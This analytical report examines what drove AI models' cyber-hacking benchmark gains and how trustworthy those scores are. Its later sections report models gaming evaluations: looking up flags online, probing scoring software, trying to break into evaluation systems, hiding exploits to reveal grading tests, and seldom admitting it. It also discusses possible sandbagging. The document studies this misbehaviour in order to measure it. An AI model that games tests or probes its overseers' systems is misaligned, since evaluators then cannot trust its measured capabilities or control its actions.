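A regression over many models could in principle do better than these pairwise comparisons. The difficulty is that compute, data, methods and release date have all advanced together. Suppose a model's skill *S* depends on its training compute *C* and on everything else that improves with time *t*, measured in years:

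> *S* = *a* + *b* · log₂ *C* + *c* · *t*

If compute doubles *g* times a year from a starting level *C₀*, then log₂ *C* = log₂ *C₀* + *g* · *t*, and the equation becomes

> *S* = (*a* + *b* · log₂ *C₀*) + (*b* · *g* + *c*) · *t*

The data determine only the sum *b* · *g* + *c*, so the fit is equally good whether compute accounts for all of the rise in capability or none of it.

Growth rates provide a little evidence about the role of compute. AISI's cyber time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, or about 2.6 doublings a year. Epoch AI says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If compute explained all of the horizon's growth, each doubling of compute would bring 1.1 doublings of the horizon, which seems plausible.

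But the models that use the most compute aren't always the most capable. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is under 0.64 doublings a year. To explain the whole trend in time horizons, each doubling of compute would have to lengthen the time horizon at least sixteenfold. This is a rough check, because the compute figures and the time-horizon trend cover periods that only partly overlap, and compute growth may have picked up since. Still, compute is unlikely to explain the whole rise up to 2025.

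Separating *b* from *c* requires models that depart from the trend, such as GPT-4.5, which used unusually high compute for its date. A family like Llama 3 would also help, because its members differ greatly in compute but little in date or method. Testing such a family on a cyber suite would give a cleaner estimate of *b*, as long as the smaller models could solve some of the tasks.

Cyber scores are easier to relate to a model's general ability than to its training compute. The 2025 forecasting study that used release dates first predicted a model's general rating from its date, then predicted its Cybench score from that rating. Such a method can forecast scores well without identifying what causes them to rise.

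Across the five models in the previous section (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview), CAISI's scores for rewriting software in another language correlate at 0.97 with its scores on difficult CTF tasks. With only five models, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.6 to nearly 1, and CAISI had to estimate one of the CTF scores.

A correlation this high supports the earlier conclusion that these models differ mostly in general skill rather than in hacking specifically. It can't show whether compute, data or training methods produced the general skill, since improving any of the three would raise both scores.

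### The closed models of 2026

Public information about the closed models of 2026 doesn't support a precise estimate of their training compute. SpaceXAI, the developer of the latest Grok models, describes Grok 4.6 as part of its "1.5T-scale" family. Even if that means 1.5 trillion parameters, estimating the model's training compute also requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, and the amount of reinforcement learning.

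GPT-6 Astra reportedly used over 100,000 GPUs, but the length of its training run isn't known. Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their useful speed and the training time. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a round number chosen for illustration, 100,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. A 30-day run would come to about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a 150-day run to about 5 × 10²⁶. Without the length of the run, it isn't even clear whether Astra used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

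In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon become so large a share of training compute that scaling it further would substantially raise the total. If that happened, training compute may have contributed more to the capability gains of 2026 than to those of 2025, but the prediction alone isn't evidence that it did.

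### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws count post-training as well as pretraining, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

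These laws are based on the assumption that very capable models usually take a lot of compute to train, not that more compute always makes a model more skilled, let alone better at hacking. A compute threshold is useful to regulators mainly because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model.

Such a threshold can miss the more capable of two models, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show. On the LessWrong estimate, GPT-4.5 used 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above California's threshold. If that was ten times GPT-4's compute and o3 used less than three times GPT-4's, the upper limit for o3 is between 0.9 and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Had SB 53 applied at the time, it could have covered GPT-4.5, which solved 2 percent of professional CTF tasks, but missed o3, which solved 59 percent.

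As training methods improve, a fixed threshold also misses more of the capable models. DeepSeek-R1-0528's pretraining used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold, although its reinforcement learning would add to that. Both laws partly allow for this problem. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it, and SB 53 requires a regular review of its definitions.

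## Training for or against cyber skill: GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

GLM-5.3's gains could have come from more post-training in general or from the security tasks that Z.ai included in it. The content of training, as distinct from the amount of compute, is a fourth possible explanation for the rise. Outsiders can rarely test this explanation because developers publish little about their training data. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each commented on whether they had trained particular models for or against hacking skill.

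### GPT-5.3-Codex: direct training to find vulnerabilities

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as "the first we’ve directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If such training has a large effect, GPT-5.3-Codex should be clearly better at finding flaws than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI released seven weeks earlier. The scores below come from the launch post and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

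| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified, using a desktop computer | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges, scenarios passed | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
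| Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, evasion | 52% | 53% |

Scores barely changed on the two tests closest to the trained skill. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to find and exploit real flaws without seeing the source code, the gain was 3 points, or about three runs out of 102. On Irregular's vulnerability research tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor, and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 beat both with 80 percent. Irregular ran the older models in a different scaffold, so small differences mean little. It also restarted GPT-5.3-Codex whenever the model gave up, which should have helped its score.

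The big gain is on OpenAI's ranges, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. Of the five scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex passed and GPT-5.2-Codex did not, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two, so only three were new for OpenAI's models.

One of those three does look like a gain in finding flaws. The model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it and work out how to exploit it. Earlier models managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. Another scenario mostly required persistence with an unreliable connection. GPT-5.3-Codex also improved sharply on Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which are not security tests. This suggests that it had become better at long computer tasks in general, which alone might explain much of the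 gain on the ranges.

In its launch post, OpenAI reports CTF scores of 77.6 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, but in the system card it says the two models match on professional-level tasks. The two comparisons may use different task sets or scoring.

This is weak evidence that direct training has little effect. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this training the model received, and a small amount might have only a small effect. If the model practised on source code, OpenAI's CVE-Bench setup would also not measure part of the benefit.

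The word "first" is more informative, because it implies that OpenAI's earlier models got their skill without this training. Those models include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76 percent on OpenAI's CTF tasks, up from 27 percent for GPT-5. They also include GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) advertised its "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" and described general improvements carrying over into other capabilities. However, the statement is only about finding vulnerabilities, so earlier models may have practised CTF tasks or other security work.

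### Mythos Preview: hacking skill without explicit training

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber skills, and calls them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and says Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all.

A developer can teach a model hacking skills without aiming to. A model that practises fixing ordinary bugs learns much of what it needs to find exploitable ones, whether or not anyone labels the practice as security work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the training data only in broad terms, as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Public internet text includes plenty of writing about exploits. Outsiders therefore have to take Anthropic's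 word that it didn't aim for hacking skill, but they can check whether the model's general skills rose at the same time.

The next table shows that Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on software engineering, mathematics and ExploitGym. The software engineering and mathematics scores are from *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026), and the ExploitGym scores are from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how many times the odds of success grew, because percentage points understate an improvement such as 81 to 94 percent.

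| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, software engineering | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 times |
| USAMO 2026, olympiad mathematics | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 times |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 67% | 83% | 2.4 times |
| ExploitGym, writing working exploits | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 times |

Neither cyber gain stands out from the general ones. CyberGym's is smaller than both, and ExploitGym's lies between them. (Odds on different tests aren't strictly comparable, because some tests separate models more sharply than others.)

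The tenfold rise on ExploitGym, from 15 solved tasks to 157 out of 898, may look too large for a by-product. But an exploit usually takes a chain of steps, and the model has to get all of them right. Suppose there are ten steps, and the chance of completing each one rises from 67 to 83 percent, as on CyberGym. The chance of completing the whole exploit then goes from

> 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 1.8% to 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 15.5%

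The close match with the real scores is partly luck, since ten is an arbitrary number. But the example still shows how a moderate general improvement can look like a sudden leap in exploit writing.

The ExploitBench results are consistent with this. Cheng and colleagues found that every model could trigger the flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but most got stuck at later steps. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while no other model did this with any of them in the standard scaffold. On the Firefox test, Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, did better after the testers removed the two most exploitable bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had correctly identified those bugs as promising but wasted effort on them because it couldn't finish exploiting them.

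Anthropic also combines hundreds of benchmarks into an index of general capability. With Mythos Preview, the index began to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic splits the trend. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough for the model. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but doesn't disclose what those advances were. They could involve better use of compute, more of it, or both.

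Looser refusals probably did not cause the jump. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and offensive cyber was one of the areas where resistance to misuse improved. As with Sol and Astra, the newer model was both stricter and better at hacking.

### Opus 4.7: an attempt to hold cyber skill back

A week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it did this or whether it worked. A developer could, for example, filter exploit code out of the training data or leave security tasks out of reinforcement learning. The Decoder reported that Anthropic "deliberately throttles cyber capabilities", but Anthropic had described only an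 experiment.

If training against cyber skill worked, Opus 4.7 should have improved less at hacking than at other things, and there are some signs that it did. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent on CyberGym, up from 67 percent for Opus 4.6, which raised its odds of success by a factor of 1.3. On OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, The Decoder reports a rise from 57.1 to 80.6 percent, which raised the odds by a factor of 3.1. Anthropic also describes a notable improvement in software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

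OfficeQA Pro isn't a coding test, though, and Opus 4.7's much better vision may have helped it with documents without helping it hack. The CyberGym figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the earlier Mythos Preview system card, and if Anthropic changed the test settings between the two models, the true gain could be smaller or zero.

Opus 4.7 also scored well below Mythos Preview on CyberGym, at 73.1 percent against 83.1. On AISI's expert-level tasks it scored 48.6 percent against 68.6, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so one would expect it to trail in hacking too, and these gaps aren't evidence that Anthropic suppressed its cyber skill.

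At least one of Opus 4.7's hacking skills still improved. Cheng and colleagues gave Anthropic's models from the past year 12 flawed smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), with eight tries at each. Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit a contract called Truebit. That is only one contract, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large reduction in all hacking skills.

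Refusals could produce the same pattern as reduced skill. If Opus 4.7 were as good at CyberGym as Mythos Preview, it would need to refuse 12 percent of the tasks to score 73.1. If it were only as good as the later Opus 4.8, which scored 78.1, refusing 6.4 percent would be enough. That rate is plausible, since GPT-5.5 refused about the same share of its Cybench runs.

Opus 4.7 was also the first model on which Anthropic tested its new classifiers for blocking cyber requests. If these were active during the benchmark, they would have lowered the score even further below the model's real skill. Anthropic could separate the explanations by running a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 on CyberGym. A score that stayed at 73 percent would mean the model's skill had lagged, and one near 80 would point to refusals.

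### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

A model can also improve during later training without getting a new name. The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested were checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training.

| Range | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, corporate network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, industrial control system | Not completed | 3 of 10 |

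In Cooling Tower, the attacker must get through ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial controls. AISI reports that the first checkpoint got stuck in the IT section, so its failure is not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The later checkpoint finished the whole attack, but the IT section may again have been the hard part.

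AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. If the improvement is real, it probably comes from post-training, because developers don't normally repeat pretraining between checkpoints. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has published what changed. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times to stop it from taking reckless actions, so the later checkpoint may have differed in behaviour as well as skill. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave this checkpoint to its partners, who may therefore have received a stronger hacking tool under the same name.

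Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to be sure of an improvement. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 7 to 65 percent with 3 successes in 10 runs and 26 to 88 percent with 6, so the two intervals mostly overlap.

The Cooling Tower result is somewhat stronger. Suppose both checkpoints were equally good, had ten runs each and succeeded three times between them. The chance that all three successes would fall to the later checkpoint is

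> (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 10.5%

Combining this result with the weaker evidence from The Last Ones, using Fisher's method, still gives a p-value of about 0.10. So the later checkpoint is probably better, but the difference could be luck. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

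Other results on these ranges are just as unsteady. dig.watch reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. Early checkpoints of Mythos 5, a newer model, didn't finish Cooling Tower at all. If one of them had the later Mythos Preview checkpoint's 30 percent success rate, its chance of failing ten times in a row would be only about 3 percent. Either that 30 percent was lucky, or success on Cooling Tower depends on something that doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next.

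### Is hacking skill a by-product?

According to dig.watch, AISI said in its evaluation of GPT-5.5 that if offensive cyber skill is a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder dropped the "if" and added that developers increasingly aren't training for these skills explicitly.

GPT-5.5 is a poor example of that because OpenAI released it after GPT-5.3-Codex and may well have given it similar training in finding vulnerabilities. It is more useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6, a difference within the margin of error. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to find vulnerabilities and Anthropic really didn't train Mythos Preview to do so, the extra training gave OpenAI no visible lead.

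The modest version of the by-product claim, that general improvement is enough to raise hacking skill, is well supported. Mythos Preview fits it, if we accept Anthropic's account, and so do the OpenAI models before GPT-5.3-Codex. It would also explain why AISI's cyber time horizons and METR's software time horizons have grown at similar rates.

The evidence is mixed on the stronger claim that training aimed at hacking adds little beyond general improvement. Extra training on CTF tasks did little for gpt-oss, and GPT-5.3-Codex didn't get measurably better at Irregular's vulnerability research tasks. But GLM-5.3 became much better at writing exploits after training that included security tasks. Targeted training may help only once a model can already handle long tasks, which gpt-oss couldn't.

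Even the modest version leaves open whether compute or better methods produced the general improvement. But if hacking skill comes with coding skill, a developer can't avoid it simply by leaving security tasks out of training, and would have to remove it deliberately, as Anthropic tried to do with Opus 4.7. Anthropic could show whether that is possible without also making the model a worse programmer by publishing how its experiment affected both skills.

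## UK AISI's study of cheating: how far the scores can be trusted

Compute, guardrails, budgets and training content can only explain a rise in skill if higher scores reflect better hacking. A model can also pass a hacking test by finding the answer online or exploiting a flaw in the scoring script. If newer models do this undetected more often than older ones did, part of the rise in scores is measurement error.

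AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive anyone.

### Five models, 475 runs each

The study covers CTF tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, AISI ran each of five models 475 times and didn't prompt any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rate for each model but the number of runs with cheating only for GPT-5.4, so the other counts below are calculated from the percentages.

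| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. Mythos Preview is a stronger hacker than Opus 4.7 but cheated slightly less, and the cheating rate of OpenAI's models didn't rise from GPT-5.4 to Sol. The differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI thinks training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats. All five models date from 2026, so the study can't show whether cheating has become more common since 2024.

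Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaks. One model, faced with a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

Some of this behaviour is itself hacking. A model that breaks into the scoring system shows offensive skill, though not the skill the task was meant to test, while a model that looks up a flag shows almost no offensive skill.

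### Attempts and successes

AISI's cheating rates include failed attempts. A language model reads the record of each run and flags it if the tested model tried to cheat at any point. In a flagged run, the tested model may still have failed the task, or it may have gone on to solve it without cheating.

The rates are also lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating. AISI checked it against examples that people had identified, but didn't report in its post what share the monitor missed.

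Hamin and Edelman, of US CAISI, instead counted the runs in which cheating produced a successful solution. They searched CAISI's past test records and reported in November 2025 that such runs made up at least 0.3 percent of the total on Cybench and 4.8 percent on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench.

CAISI found only four such cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and in all four the model used solutions published online. Every model tried to guess a flag at least once, but no guess worked. Cheating was easier on CVE-Bench. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system accepted this as a solution.

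AISI has people read the transcripts to check how the model got its result and keep successes achieved by cheating out of its published scores. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the capability results it has published. Reviewers can't rely on what the models say about themselves, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87 percent of cases.

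Manual review can miss things too. In the July tests in which agents gained access to GitHub, AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because of unusual network traffic. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, according to its *Incident Report*. Until it publishes the results, its assurance about cheating is credible but incomplete.

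### How much cheating could add

Suppose the manual review had failed completely, and every flagged run had wrongly counted as a success. A model with a measured score *S* and a share *c* of flagged runs would then have an honest score of *S* − *c*. For an older model 1 and a newer model 2, the true gap lies in this range:

> (*S₂* − *S₁*) − *c₂* ≤ true gap ≤ (*S₂* − *S₁*) + *c₁*

The lower end assumes that all of the newer model's cheating succeeded and none of the older model's did. The table applies this assumption to gaps from earlier sections, in percentage points. AISI's study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's rows use 14.1, the highest rate AISI found for any model.

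| Comparison | Measured gap | Most that cheating could add | Smallest true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert tasks, Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview | 20.0 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| AISI's expert tasks, Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5 | 2.8 | 11.4 | None; the order could reverse |
| The Last Ones, share of steps, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 18.8 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, Sol to Astra | 23.0 | 14.1 | 8.9 |
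| Zero Energy, Sol to Astra | 100 | 14.1 | 85.9 |

Cheating at these rates could account for the small lead of one contemporary model over another, but not for the larger gaps. If cheating had inflated both scores in a comparison to the same extent, the errors would nearly cancel. For example, removing every flagged run from both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview would widen the gap between them slightly, to 21.3 points.

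Cheating that the monitor missed could raise the bound. But it would erase the 20-point gap only if the monitor missed about three fifths of Mythos Preview's cheating, all of that cheating succeeded, and none of Opus 4.7's cheating did.

The same calculation works for time horizons. The invented model from the time-horizon section has an 80 percent horizon of 20 minutes. If false successes made up 7.8 percent of its runs at every task length, its measured horizon would be 31 minutes. At 14.1 percent it would be 41 minutes, about double the true figure. AISI's horizon doubled roughly 3.2 times between late 2024 and February 2026, so if the earliest models never cheated, a 14.1 percent cheating rate could account for about a third of those doublings.

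These bounds assume that cheating is spread evenly across tasks, which is a serious weakness. If Mythos Preview had five attempts at each task, its 37 flagged runs would be enough to cover every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's suite. Cheating may well cluster on such tasks, since AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. Confidence in the scores for the hardest tasks therefore depends mainly on the manual review.

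A flaw in the test can also help a model in every run, whatever its usual cheating rate. Help Net Security reports that the router fault on Zero Energy let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so it could skip the external machines. AISI disclosed this and still counted the runs as solved. The bound in the table doesn't cover this kind of error.

### METR's two answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

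METR's attempt to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

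| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, which makes the gap equal to about 19 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

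The effect is so large because it falls on the longest tasks. When METR discards the cheating runs, it has no data left for several of them. If Sol fails those tasks, the fitted curve drops for tasks longer than a few hours. If it passes them, the suite has almost no other tasks that could lower the curve. Mythos Preview's cyber horizon is uncertain for a similar reason.

Counting every cheating run as a failure may also make the 11.3-hour figure too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcuts hadn't existed. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

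Sol's cheating wasn't unusual in AISI's cyber tests, where GPT-5.4 cheated more often. METR suggests that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats, so the rate in one test suite may be a poor guide to the rate in another. The 24-fold difference is therefore a reason for caution about cyber evaluations, but it can't be used to estimate their error.

### Scores without an audit

The risk is greater for public benchmarks, because a model with internet access can look up the solutions. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive cyber tasks and had each run audited. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Models cheated in 37.1 percent of passes, and this inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

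Cheated passes made up about 15 percent of all runs in UK AISI's study, compared with 0.3 percent on Cybench in CAISI's records. The tasks and test settings may explain much of the difference, but newer models may also be better at finding solutions online. In CAISI's records, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most recent models, found Cybench solutions online.

The best Cybench score of November 2025 was 82 percent. If 37.1 percent of the passes behind it had involved cheating, the score without them would have been about 52 percent. That would still be a large rise from 10 percent in early 2024, even if no early model had cheated. This is only an illustration, because Kouremetis' rate may not apply to those runs. If cheating had inflated the score fivefold, the score without it would have been about 16 percent.

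Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. A tester who gives such a warning to a newer model but not to its predecessor could therefore make the newer model look weaker than it is.

More recent results suggest that some of the newest closed models cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time, and open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. The tests weren't specific to hacking. If the pattern holds for hacking tests, cheating is unlikely to explain Astra's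 lead, and tests that aren't audited for cheating may overstate the ability of open-weight models.

### Errors that lower scores

Other errors make models look worse than they are. These include refusals, tight token limits and weak scaffolds, which can stop a model from using skill it has. AISI doesn't say how much its simple scaffold alone lowers scores in the time-horizon series. When comparing open-weight and closed models, AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

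Using the same scaffold for every model lowers the scores but doesn't necessarily distort the trend. The series overstates growth if a better scaffold would help older models most, and understates it if newer models would benefit most. On Zero Energy, a better scaffold could raise only Sol's success rate, which would narrow its gap with the Astra models.

A model could also underperform deliberately, for instance if it recognises a test and has a reason to hide its skill. Neither AISI's cheating study nor METR's post on Sol estimates how much this lowers scores, if it happens at all. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. That awareness would make deliberate failure possible, but it isn't evidence that Sol failed on purpose.

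Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest tasks, so it can't have held back there. Nor can the Astra models have held back on Zero Energy, at least in their success rate. Deliberate underperformance could matter more for low scores, such as Sol's zero on the same range. If Sol failed there on purpose, the gap between it and the Astra models overstates the growth in skill. Sol's cheating elsewhere is weak evidence that it didn't fail on purpose, because a model that breaks the rules to find a flag is presumably trying to pass.
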